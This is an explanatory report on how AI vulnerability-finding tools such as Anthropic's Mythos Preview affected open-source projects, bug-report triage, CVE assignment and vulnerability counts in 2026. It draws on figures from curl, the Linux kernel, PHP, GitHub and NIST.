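On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to its AI model Mythos Preview. Anthropic had decided not to release the model to the public. The partners build or maintain essential software, and include Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. After a month, Anthropic reported that they had found more than 10,000 high-severity flaws in their software. Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's delivery network, had found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical. Its team considered the model's false-positive rate better than that of human testers.

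By October the total had reached at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Outsiders cannot check most of them. Anthropic's published review of open-source findings had confirmed about 6,000 by November, so nearly all the others presumably come from partners. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and quietly patch never appear in Anthropic's public record. Vendors' updates offer some indirect support for the total. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release, and Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in July, up from 309 a year earlier.

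By 22 May, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and had 23,019 findings, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 to be real (90.6%) and agreed with the severity rating for 1,094 (62.4%). Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 and predicted nearly 3,900 confirmed high-severity flaws. That prediction assumes that reviewers would confirm the unchecked findings at the same rate.

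One of the confirmed flaws was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificate that identifies a website and so impersonate a bank or an email provider. Anthropic's dashboard lists thirteen CVEs for wolfSSL and twelve each for LibreOffice and the remote-desktop program FreeRDP, but only one for OpenSSL. Earlier searches may have left less to find in OpenSSL. Some projects also fix and publish flaws faster than others, which would raise their counts so far.

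In June, Trail of Bits published figures for the first week of Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme with the company. Engineers worked on 19 projects, including curl, Python and the Go language. They submitted 64 pull requests (proposed code changes) and filed 51 issues (public bug reports). By publication, maintainers had merged 37 of the pull requests and fixed and closed 19 of the issues.

Neither number is a count of vulnerabilities, because many of the pull requests added tests, scanning tools or features that maintainers had long wanted. The public tally also leaves out many flaws, since several projects accept security reports only through private channels. Trail of Bits puts the total at "hundreds of discovered bugs" without saying how many the projects have confirmed. In one case, the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote and merged eight fixes within hours of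 a private report.

Trail of Bits' engineers checked every security finding before it reached a maintainer. Anthropic sends many findings without such a check, sometimes because maintainers ask it to, so its count of reports includes an unknown number of mistakes.

### The Mythos test on curl

curl transfers data over the internet and runs in billions of phones, cars and servers. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation. The access did not arrive for weeks, and in the end someone who already had it ran the scan for him. The report came on 6 May 2026 and covered 178,000 lines of code.

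The Mythos report on curl listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, found the word a little amusing, since only the AI itself had confirmed them. He and curl's security team spent several hours reviewing the five. Three were false positives, because they described limitations that curl's documentation already explains. The team classed the fourth as an ordinary bug. The fifth was a real vulnerability of low severity, and the team scheduled its publication for the next release in late June. The report also described bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities. Stenberg counted about twenty, with barely any false positives.

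Other AI tools, including AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security, had prompted between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more of their findings became CVEs. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing" and said he saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. But in the same post, he wrote that AI tools find security flaws significantly better than any traditional code analyser.

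The comparison has limits, some of which Stenberg acknowledges. The earlier tools searched code that still contained many easy bugs, which curl's developers had fixed before the Mythos scan. Mythos also scanned the code only once, while the other results had built up over months, and repeated runs of the same model often find different flaws. The test therefore gives a fair idea of what one Mythos scan adds to a project that several AI tools have already searched, but it is much weaker evidence about projects that AI tools have never searched.

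In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the company's new OSS Scanner to find a more serious flaw, a use-after-free error in how curl handles uploads over HTTP/2, a common web protocol. In rare conditions, a malicious server could have exploited it to run its own code on the user's machine. curl's team rated the flaw high severity, its first at that level since October 2023, and released a fix on 14 October, two weeks ahead of schedule. The Mythos report in May had said that it covered curl's HTTP/2 code and found no memory-safety vulnerabilities, so the first scan missed the flaw unless a later change introduced it.

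curl then joined OSS Scanner as a participant. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes a free service that sends projects the model's findings directly, without human review. The first batch arrived on 5 November and contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one that the analysis rated medium and 44 low. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) gives the team's initial verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
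|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The wrong one recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it described. Only 11% of the findings were vulnerabilities, but 41 of the 45 described a real problem in the code. By then, curl had also become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so the team might have accepted a few more of the findings as vulnerabilities in May.

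By November 2026, curl's team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, counting those from all finders. The project had published 188 in its whole history up to early May.

### From findings to CVEs

AI searches have produced many more findings than CVEs. In July, VulnCheck, a firm that tracks vulnerabilities and attacks, compared Anthropic's 23,019 open-source findings with 126 published CVEs, or about 0.5%. This understates the yield, because maintainers had not seen most of those findings. Anthropic's public ledger, which lists findings it has reported or plans to report, had 1,611 entries at the time, and 126 CVEs is equal to about 8% of that number.

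By 9 November, the number of CVEs attributed to Anthropic had grown to 442, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck puts this at roughly 0.5% of all CVEs published in 2026, which is a different measure from the 0.5% in July. The 442 CVEs are about 1.2% of Anthropic's findings.

Anthropic's dashboard lists fewer CVEs, at 230. VulnCheck counts any CVE that names Anthropic as a finder, while the dashboard counts only findings from Anthropic's open-source programme, which probably explains most of the difference. The dashboard also lists 503 GitHub Security Advisories, notices with their own identifiers that projects publish on the code-hosting site GitHub. The table compares Anthropic's latest figures with those from May. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to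 a security mailing list, reproduced some of the May figures at the time.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | – | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | – | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| CVE or GitHub identifiers | 88 | 733 |

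The last row covered only patched flaws in May, but in November it covered every identifier, including those for unpatched flaws. A single flaw can have both a CVE and a GitHub advisory, and one FreeBSD finding has two CVEs.

#### The review queue

Most of the drop occurs before any maintainer sees a finding. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or "vulnerability hypothesis" that Claude produced, before anyone has sorted it. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, and Anthropic had sent 3,225 directly to maintainers. At least 28,000 others, three-quarters of the total, had reached neither group.

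Anthropic attributes this to its limited human capacity to validate findings, which it describes as the bottleneck in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The queue is also getting longer. Between the two dates in the table, candidates increased by about 91 a day and reports to maintainers by about 21. In June, Garrity estimated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that reporting the first 23,019 candidates at the initial pace would take about 2.4 years.

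#### Embargoes and slow repairs

Secrecy explains much less of the drop. Anthropic normally withholds details for 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch. In November its dashboard displayed fewer than 100 of the 230 CVEs, but the total of 230 includes the hidden ones. Embargoes affected outside counts more over the summer, partly because Anthropic published late. By late July more than 150 findings had passed the company's own deadline, according to VulnCheck, and Anthropic did not update its ledger until late August.

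The small number of patches drew early criticism. In June, Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic had given three reasons for the low number in its May update: most reports were still within the 90-day window, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded.

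The first reason no longer holds for those early reports. Maintainers had received 1,596 of them by 22 May, and the 90 days had run out for all of them by late August. Even if all 629 patches in the November count were for these reports, about 60% of the reports would still lack a known patch. Some of these must have been fixed without an announcement, and others will have been duplicates or mistakes. Overload plausibly explains many of the rest, since several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

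VulnCheck gives an even lower figure of 217 fixed findings, which Poireault (2026) also reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The figure counts ledger entries marked as fixed, and the ledger shows a finding's details only when its disclosure window closes. That delay probably explains much of the gap between 217 and 629. Cornelißen compared VulnCheck's criticism with the dashboard and concluded that some of it is right and some relies on a reading that Anthropic's numbers do not support. Even so, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found in September that one of Anthropic's CVE lists had 70 entries and another had 82, so outsiders have reason to treat the exact totals with some caution.

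#### Bugs that get no CVE

Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory. Some ship a fix without one, and others publish only on GitHub. Maintainers may also confirm a bug but decline to treat it as a vulnerability, as curl's team did with 36 of its 45 findings in November. The number of CVEs therefore understates how many real bugs the searches found. Of the 5,087 findings that maintainers had received by November, at most 733, or 14%, had a CVE or GitHub advisory identifier.

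#### Duplicates and overcounting

In early September, Anthropic had marked two findings in its ledger as duplicates of its other findings. By November it had marked 1,654, about 23% of the ledger's 7,349 entries. VulnCheck gives a rate of 4.4% because it divides by all candidates, although Anthropic applies the label only to findings in the ledger. Anthropic's count of reports was lower in November than in October because it removed the duplicates and some findings it had withdrawn. If the share is similar among the candidates still in the queue, thousands of them are duplicates. The share of duplicates was higher in OpenAI's search of its own systems.

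Other people sometimes find the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 findings that projects had already patched by the time Anthropic reported them. AISLE and Anthropic both found one OpenSSL flaw, which AISLE had fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Such overlaps will probably be more common the longer findings wait to be reported.

Early totals of "high-severity" flaws that rely on the model's own ratings are probably also too high. Among the ledger's findings that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way, according to Garrity's September analysis.

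The most disputed figure is Anthropic's true-positive rate, the share of findings that the outside firms judged to be real, which had reached 94.2% by November. VulnCheck doubts it because so many findings turned out to be duplicates or were withdrawn. Anthropic's definition counts bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because they lie outside what the project tries to defend against. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable, though slow, measure of impact.

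curl's results in November show how much depends on the definition. If every real problem in the code counts, the scanner was right about 41 of 45 findings, or 91%, which is close to Anthropic's rate. If only vulnerabilities count, it was right about five. Other projects may well accept a larger share, because curl is unusually well tested and the scanner itself had rated nearly all of these findings low. Outside firms, by contrast, review the findings that look most serious first, so their 94.2% may not hold for the 28,000 candidates still waiting.

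## How maintainers and numbering bodies sort the reports

After a finding passes a review queue like Anthropic's, it enters another queue at the affected project, where a few maintainers decide whether it is correct and what to do about it. The CVE Program calls triage "the main bottleneck" in a summary of survey answers from its July forum.

### The steps of triage

Alpha-Omega's guide for newcomers, *Handling Your First GHSA*, explains that for most projects on GitHub, the work starts when a project administrator receives a private report. The administrator reads it to find out which code is reported as vulnerable, what an attacker would have to control, and what the attacker would gain. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, Daubois (2026) writes that impact is the part reporters most often gloss over, even though it determines the severity.

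The maintainer then tries to reproduce the failure. PHP's team runs the reporter's script with sanitizers switched on, using Linux, macOS, Windows or any other platform the report needs. A crash that appears only on one custom build is weak evidence of a flaw in the PHP that websites run. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* is stricter and requires every report to include a reproducer (a way to trigger the bug and confirm that it happened), on the grounds that a bug nobody can reproduce is not exploitable. The rule helps maintainers ration their time, but the reasoning behind it is weaker, because some real flaws, like the one planted in systemd for DARPA's contest, do not show on the first run.

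A failure that maintainers can reproduce must also count as a vulnerability under the project's own policy. PHP's policy excludes attacks that begin with malicious PHP code and escapes from `open_basedir`, a setting that limits which folders a script can open. It also excludes cases where a website's programmer passes unsafe input straight to a database function, since that mistake is in the website, not in PHP. Many of the excluded problems are real bugs, and the team accepts reports of them in its public tracker. For the kernel, a security bug must give an attacker a capability they should not have on a correctly configured production system. Most bugs sent to the kernel's security team do not meet that requirement.

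Maintainers next check for duplicates among open reports and merged fixes. Crashes in different functions can come from the same mistake, so a maintainer may have to trace two reports to their cause before seeing that they match. The kernel team insists on an exact version number partly because many reports concern bugs that are already fixed.

Last, the maintainer sets a severity. curl's team grades the problem itself as low, medium, high or critical rather than using CVSS scores, because the developers cannot know how people use curl (Stenberg, 2026, *a CVE dispute*).

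When curl still paid a bounty, seven experienced maintainers handled its security reports. According to Stenberg, someone usually replied within an hour, but assessing a report took anywhere from hours to several days and normally involved several maintainers. If the flaw was real, they also had to write a patch, find the change that had introduced it, write an advisory and keep the reporter informed.

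### Invalid reports and growing queues

An invalid report can take as long to judge as a valid one. Reproducing a bug once proves that it exists, but a failed attempt may only mean that the maintainer used the wrong version, compiler or settings, so they have to try other conditions before closing the report. Daubois writes that a crash from raw model output that doesn't reproduce takes "just as long to rule out as a real bug takes to confirm". A valid report takes more work in the end because somebody must repair the code, but users benefit from the repair.

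In the 15 weeks from 1 July to 14 October 2026, PHP's team published 15 CVEs and closed 106 reports that were not vulnerabilities, duplicated something already in the queue or could not be reproduced. That averages about one CVE and seven closures a week.

A CVE identifies a flaw, while a report is a message about one, so the 15 CVEs don't show that 12% of the reports were valid. Several people may report the same flaw, and one report may describe several flaws. Some of the 15 CVEs may stem from reports that arrived before July, and a flaw that the team confirmed but had not yet fixed by October appears in neither count. Some of the 106 closed reports were still useful, because the team turns them into hardening work, which makes PHP sturdier without fixing a vulnerability.

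Daubois acknowledges a backlog at PHP. In an invented example of how a backlog develops, a team starts with an empty queue, receives 10 reports a week and finishes 8. After 15 weeks the queue holds 30 reports, and a new one waits almost four weeks for its turn. If 16 reports arrive each week instead, the queue reaches 120 and the wait is 15 weeks. When arrivals fall back to 8 a week, the queue stops growing but does not shrink.

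### curl's bounty and the fabricated reports

In April 2019, curl began paying for vulnerability reports through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. Over almost seven years, it confirmed 87 vulnerabilities through the programme and paid more than $100,000 in rewards. Stenberg wrote in January 2026 that somewhat more than 15% of submissions used to describe real vulnerabilities, but that the share fell below 5% starting in 2025.

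Many of the bad reports came from language models. Jessy Ayala told the CVE Program's forum that such submissions can cite files and functions that do not exist in the project. Stenberg also blamed people, saying that some reporters went to extreme lengths to argue that a harmless oddity was critical but would not help fix anything.

LWN recounts that Stenberg tried several remedies before giving up on the bounty. A new form asked reporters whether they had used AI, but after three or four honest answers, they stopped admitting it. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026.

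HackerOne's figures leave it unclear how much bounties contributed to curl's trouble. Stenberg suspected that the prospect of payment explained much of it. Over the previous four quarters, reports to curl had risen sharply, but reports to other open-source programmes on the platform, including those of Ruby, Node and Rails, had stayed flat or declined slightly, even though those projects also paid bounties.

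When the bounty ended, curl also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub's private reporting form. The team found that it could not publish or label invalid reports there, and that GitHub emailed the full text of each report. Curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March without the rewards. Reports had dropped substantially by late February, which looked like success.

### Reports that are usually right

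The relief did not last. In the week to 11 April, curl received seven reports and confirmed one, and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* put the rate of reports for the year so far at a little over twice the 2025 rate. By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

The reports had also become much better. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of one of Stenberg's posts, puts the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities at about 15 to 16%, back to its level before 2025. About 43% more of the reports that curl received before November described an ordinary bug, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner*. If both averages hold over the same months, nearly six in ten reports identified a flaw in the code. Stenberg dates the change to spring 2026, and fabricated reports have practically vanished since then. All of the hundreds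 of reports that curl received in the months before November involved AI to some extent.

This improvement made the maintainers' job harder, because they can close a false report with a reply but must fix the flaw described in a true one. In late May, halfway through the release cycle, curl already had a record twelve confirmed vulnerabilities to fix and announce. The number had reached eighteen by 12 June, when Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* saw no reason to expect a slowdown. The October release fixed 22. In May, Stenberg wrote that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. He had already been working about 50 hours a week before adding late evenings.

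The kernel's security list went through the same change. Willy Tarreau, a long-serving kernel maintainer, described it in a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced:

| Period | Reports to the kernel security list | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| About two years earlier | 2 to 3 a week | Not described |
| The year before 2026 | About 10 a week | The increase was all "AI slop" |
| Early 2026 | 5 to 10 a day | Mostly correct |

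The list now receives about as many reports in a day as it once did in two to four weeks, and the team has had to recruit more maintainers. A report is "correct" here if the bug exists, even if it is an ordinary bug. Most reports to the list concern ordinary bugs, according to a complaint in the kernel documentation.

Tarreau also said that every day two people would report the same bug after finding it with similar tools, which the team had never seen before. By May, Linux creator Linus Torvalds considered the private list "almost entirely unmanageable" because of such duplicates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. Maintainers were spending their time matching reports and pointing people to fixes that were weeks old. Because the list was private, researchers could not check whether someone else had already reported the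 same bug.

The kernel's reports became mostly correct early in 2026, at about the same time as curl's, so better models are a more likely cause of the improvement than the end of curl's bounty. Ending it may have discouraged some careless reporters, but it reduced the volume of reports for a few weeks at most.

Other projects report a similar mix. GNOME (2026), which makes a desktop environment for Linux, found by July that reports written without AI had become "moderately unusual", and it redesigned its process around AI-assisted reports. In a survey of participants at the CVE Program's forum, some said report volumes had grown tenfold or more, while a minority reported no meaningful change. Several noted that obvious nonsense was disappearing and that incorrect reports now often looked professional. Triage teams could once dismiss some reports after a quick reading, but good presentation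 has made that riskier. The forum's organisers called the survey a beta test, and respondents had chosen to attend an event about AI and vulnerabilities, so the results may overstate the strain on the average project.

### Rules for AI-assisted reporters

In early May 2026, Tarreau proposed new wording for the kernel's rules to separate security bugs from ordinary ones. Torvalds wanted to go further and suggested that any security bug found with AI should be public, as recorded in *Documentation* (Peisach, 2026), a message in the same mailing-list discussion. Under the current kernel documentation, reporters should treat such bugs as public because several researchers tend to find them at once, often on the same day. Reporters should still keep the reproducer private until a maintainer asks for it.

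The same document has a long section on AI, which says that reports must be short and in plain text, with the essential facts at the top. They should state what an attacker can do and leave out speculation about consequences. The reporter should test the reproducer, ask the tool for a fix and test that too. Anyone who ignores these points risks getting no answer. The document also advises against reporting unimportant bugs in a file that has only one maintainer and that nobody has touched for more than a year, because the file probably has almost no users left and such a bug does not deserve a maintainer's time.

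The PHP team welcomes reports from people who used AI to find the issue or write the report, provided they have reproduced the issue on a real build, checked it against the policy and understood what they are sending.

Requiring proof works well against invented flaws, because a model cannot easily demonstrate a bug that doesn't exist. It does little to separate vulnerabilities from other bugs. Writing a reproducer used to be one of the hardest parts of a researcher's job, but Stenberg says it now takes "a prompt or two". Anthropic sent its 45 findings to curl in November with reproducers, and the team accepted only five as vulnerabilities. A Trail of Bits engineer's week-long review of curl in June produced 22 issues, of which curl had by then confirmed one as a vulnerability.

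The evidence on proposed patches is mixed. The kernel documentation encourages reporters to include them, saying that many AI tools are better at writing code than evaluating it and that even a wrong fix helps a maintainer understand the bug. Ken Williams of Broadcom told the CVE Program's forum that AI can identify a genuine flaw and still recommend a weak repair. curl's experience is closer to Williams's account. Several of Anthropic's November findings came with patches, and a few of those patches were almost exactly what the code needed. More often, a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the 41 real problems were still open when Stenberg described the batch.

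Maintainers still complain about the length of reports, and none of the rules seems to have fixed this. Stenberg writes that reports now run to hundreds of lines and are often repetitive. In a good one, a person briefly explains the problem in an opening paragraph. Stig Palmquist, who represents a network of Perl software archives, told the forum that long AI-written submissions make real findings harder to assess.

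A more promising approach is to have someone else sort the reports before they reach maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot with Microsoft's MDASH system in which Microsoft and GitHub reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Each project received an average of fewer than 17 reports, instead of hundreds or more. The sorting still takes labour, but it falls to two companies that can afford it.

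### AI on the receiving side

PHP's team also uses AI to work through its queue. It has access to Daybreak Red, the highest tier of an OpenAI programme for approved defenders. The model traces a reporter's demonstration through PHP's engine and checks whether the claimed impact is real. It also groups different reports that have the same underlying cause and suggests which to read first. Team members make the final decisions, set every severity rating, and write or review every patch. They try to reproduce a problem before sharing any analysis with the reporter.

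Ayala's group at Irvine is developing a tool called MINT for projects without such access. It checks whether the files and functions in a report exist, compares the claimed severity with the project's policy, and writes a summary for a maintainer to verify. The check for missing files would have caught many of the fabricated reports of 2025. It will catch fewer now that most reports describe real code, so the comparison with project policy probably matters more.

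Neither PHP nor Ayala's group has measured how much time these tools save. The best available evidence comes from the forum's survey, in which researchers were generally positive about automation, while open-source maintainers tended to report little reduction in manual work. This split is unsurprising, because when researchers write reports faster, someone else has more of them to read. Participants also said that AI had sped up writing CVE descriptions and advisories, reproducing bugs and translating messages, but not by enough to offset the growth in volume.

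One reason to keep people in charge, Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA told the forum, is that a model that sorts reports can misclassify them, fail without warning, or be manipulated. Reports come from strangers, who can write them to influence the model. Dismissing a real flaw is also worse than accepting a false alarm, because the flaw stays in the software, while the false alarm takes an afternoon to deal with.

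### Pauses and public handling

Some teams have stopped accepting reports for a time. curl accepted none in July 2026, and Stenberg ignored the one sent to his private address. Stenberg (2026) called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers reviewed neglected code, took holidays and felt better within days, and no paying customer complained. But the pause did not reduce the supply of reports. They hardly slowed at other projects where Stenberg is on the security team, and he expected a burst of held-back reports and duplicates in August.

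The OpenJS Foundation (2026), which supports widely used JavaScript projects, went further and suspended all its security operations from 17 September to 6 October, citing volunteer burnout. The foundation is also a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), so the pause stopped it from numbering flaws as well as triaging them.

curl changed its procedure more permanently on October 26, when it began asking researchers to report low- and medium-severity flaws as public issues on GitHub and to keep only high and critical ones private. Over the last few years, more than 90% of submissions have turned out to be below high severity. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* that a maintainer labels each new issue for assessment, and anyone may comment until the team settles on low severity, medium severity or no vulnerability. People who disagree can argue for a reassessment afterwards.

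Stenberg does not expect this to reduce the work each report takes. He hopes that more people will share it, and that outsiders will spot related mistakes before a release. At present, researchers run their models on curl's fixes as soon as the project publishes them and report whatever the fixes missed, which creates another round of triage. The change also gives attackers slightly longer to exploit minor flaws, and it is too early to tell whether the benefits outweigh that risk. In the first weeks, by Stenberg's account, curl's maintainers still did most of the hard work on Anthropic's 45 findings.

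### Who assigns the number

Projects that are CNAs number a confirmed flaw almost at once. curl's team gets a number with a single automated request. The PHP Group has numbered flaws in its own software since 2019 and publishes them when a fix is ready.

Being a CNA also brings obligations. Before its July break, curl's team learned that the CVE Program's rules require an answer within 72 hours for some critical vulnerabilities. Stenberg replied that the organisation above curl in the CVE hierarchy could assign CVE numbers in an emergency, and this proved unnecessary. A CNA also cannot avoid work by refusing to number minor flaws. curl's team discussed dismissing all low-severity flaws, but the CVE Program has an appeals process, and another body would then issue the number. The team can only be stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. One target is the growing number of reports in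 which a model combines curl's options in a sequence that no real application would use.

Daniel Larson of CISA told the forum that AI tools are finding vulnerabilities in dependencies and abandoned projects where nobody is clearly responsible for the CVE. These cases go to a CNA of last resort, which seldom knows the code. It would normally ask the supplier, but an abandoned project has no supplier, and an active project's supplier may be too busy to answer before the disclosure deadline. The CNA may therefore have to decide with incomplete technical information. If the responsible owner is found later, the CNA has to transfer the record to them. Difficult cases can involve several last-resort CNAs.

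Forum participants widely agreed that CVE assignment needs work, but they agreed little on how to change it and reached no clear consensus on broader reform. They named how CNAs operate and the format of CVE records among the areas most in need of improvement. Some asked mainly for stability because they had no spare staff to adapt to new rules.

### GitHub's queue

GitHub is a CNA, and many projects that are not CNAs get their numbers from it. Its staff also check advisories and add details that let GitHub's tools warn developers whose software depends on the flawed component. GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* shows that it published about 2,900 CVEs in 2025, including 598 in the first quarter and 883 in the last. In May 2026, GitHub received almost 4,000 requests.

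The table's figures come from GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026), except those for private reports, which come from the security company Aviatrix's summary of GitHub's data. The monthly figure for 2025 is calculated from GitHub's statement that requests had grown nearly tenfold in a year.

| Measure | Earlier level | Spring 2026 |
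|---|---|---|
| Private vulnerability reports | About 550 a week (January 2026) | Over 3,000 a week |
| Advisories that projects create | About 650 a week | Over 5,000 a week |
| Requests for a CVE | Roughly 400 (May 2025) | Almost 4,000 (May 2026) |

GitHub's reviewers completed 1,560 reviews in May, about five times their usual monthly total and the most in the database's history, but the number of incoming advisories grew faster. The team has not consistently met its own targets since mid-April. Processing times rose to about a week, then to several weeks for a meaningful share of advisories. Daubois was still describing waits of weeks in October.

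GitHub's reviews are normally much faster. Help Net Security's *In GitHub’s advisory pipeline, some advisories move faster than others* reports that after June 2022, GitHub reviewed 95% of projects' own advisories within five days, and half of them in less than one. A long review delays the automatic warnings but not the patch itself, so the developers who need a fix may not hear about it even after the project has released it.

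GitHub reported that more than 1.7 million repositories had turned on private vulnerability reporting, so a growing number of projects can receive reports this way. In October, GitHub put limits on these reports. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *GitHub Slams the Brakes on Private Vulnerability Reports*, read this as an admission that a disclosure process that relies on human maintainers does not scale. At the end of November, Evans (2026), in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub*, still described researchers as using private reporting at record scale.

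### What the NVD now analyses

The NVD had fallen behind well before this surge. Its backlog dates from early 2024. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 they ran nearly a third above the same period a year earlier. Under the selective policy that NIST adopted on 15 April 2026, three groups of records, which The Hacker News (2026) lists, get priority:

- flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities;
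- flaws in software that the federal government uses;
- flaws in "critical software" as a presidential order defines it, which includes programs that run with elevated privileges or control access to data.

Everything else is "Not Scheduled". NIST also moved the whole backlog from before 1 March 2026 into that category, so those records now have no date for analysis. Until April, NIST reanalysed every modified record. It now does so only if it knows that the change materially affects its earlier analysis.

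An official named Booth defended the database's policy in *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026)|Infosecurity Magazine, saying, "We want to focus on the ones that are important". NIST concedes that its criteria will miss some high-impact flaws.

NIST had always analysed flaws in CISA's catalogue first, so none of the backlogged records was in it. The criteria work least well for new flaws in little-known components. An obscure library built into a private company's product may meet none of the three criteria on the day its CVE appears. NIST then adds no product list to the record unless someone emails to request one, the federal government is found to use the library, or CISA learns that attackers are exploiting the flaw.

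## How many severe vulnerabilities are published, and how many trace to AI

Despite these queues, CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) published more than twice as many CVEs a day in 2026 as in 2025. Sources that count CVEs agree on this increase to within a few per cent. They agree much less on how many of the new flaws are severe, because organisations score the same flaw differently. The number of flaws that AI helped to find is the hardest to establish, because nobody has to disclose AI's role.

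### Counting the year's CVEs

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Jerry Gamblin's website CVE.ICU counted 48,150 CVEs for all of 2025 and 97,664 for 2026 up to the morning of 14 November. The daily average rose 2.3-fold, from about 132 to 308. VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by the previous afternoon. If CVEs continue to be published at 2026's average rate, CVE.ICU's total will reach about 112,000 by 31 December.

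Most of the growth came after April. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that July also passed 10,000. Security company Sonatype's briefing *The AI Vulnerability Storm, Detailed* (2026) reports a record 6,304 submissions to the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) in March, and SQ Magazine counted 6,153 NVD records for April. By these counts, the monthly number rose by about a fifth from January to April and by about three-quarters from April to August.

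The increase continued in the autumn. In late September, CISA reported more than 67,000 CVEs for the year so far, and CNAs published about 30,000 more by mid-November. That is roughly 12,000 a month, even if CISA's figure dated from the end of August.

The totals all come from the same public catalogue, but they differ partly because some go by the year in the CVE number and others by publication date. Ten of the twelve flaws that OpenSSL fixed in January 2026 have 2025 CVE numbers, so the first method counts them in 2025 and the second in 2026. The totals also differ in whether they include rejected records and in when the data was copied. According to Computer Weekly, FIRST's final total for 2025 was 49,972, about 1,800 more than CVE.ICU's. The two November totals were 2.6% apart, and both gaps are small compared with a doubling.

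### Why the forecasts fell short

FIRST, which owns CVSS, also forecasts the number of CVEs each year. In February its median forecast for 2026 was 59,427, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673. SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026) quotes FIRST's warning that 70,000 to 100,000 were "entirely possible". APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that a mid-year update raised the estimate to roughly 66,000. CISA's count had passed that by late September, and experts were by then projecting 96,000 for the year, according to Greig. CVE.ICU's count passed 96,000 with almost seven weeks of the year left.

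The mid-year estimate left no room for further growth in the monthly number of CVEs. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) used data up to 30 April to forecast 65,632 CVEs for the year. Its figures imply that CNAs had published about 20,300 by that date, which leaves about 5,700 a month for the rest of the year. That is fewer than they published in March or April and about half the number in July or August.

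Gamblin describes the first four months as 46% above forecast, a figure that APNIC's summary repeats. However, he compares them with a forecast of 43,757 for the year, below the median of 59,427 that SecureWorld reports. A third of that median is about 19,800, so by this measure the year was almost exactly on course until the end of April and departed from the forecast only after that. FIRST's February interval will probably contain the final total, but its upper end is almost four times its lower end, so it was little help for planning.

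### The number and share of severe flaws

Severe flaws may be increasing only because flaws of every kind are, so the table gives shares as well as counts where the data allows, with percentages calculated from the counts. The figure for critical CVEs in 2025 comes from Gamblin's total of 3,984, reported by The Stack, and the April figure comes from SQ Magazine. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives Google's figures. *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard* gives the vendor figures, which cover records from twenty organisations, including Microsoft, Apple, Oracle, GitHub and the Linux kernel project.

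| Measure | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Critical, all CVEs | 332 a month in 2025 (8.3%) | 533 in April 2026 (8.7%) |
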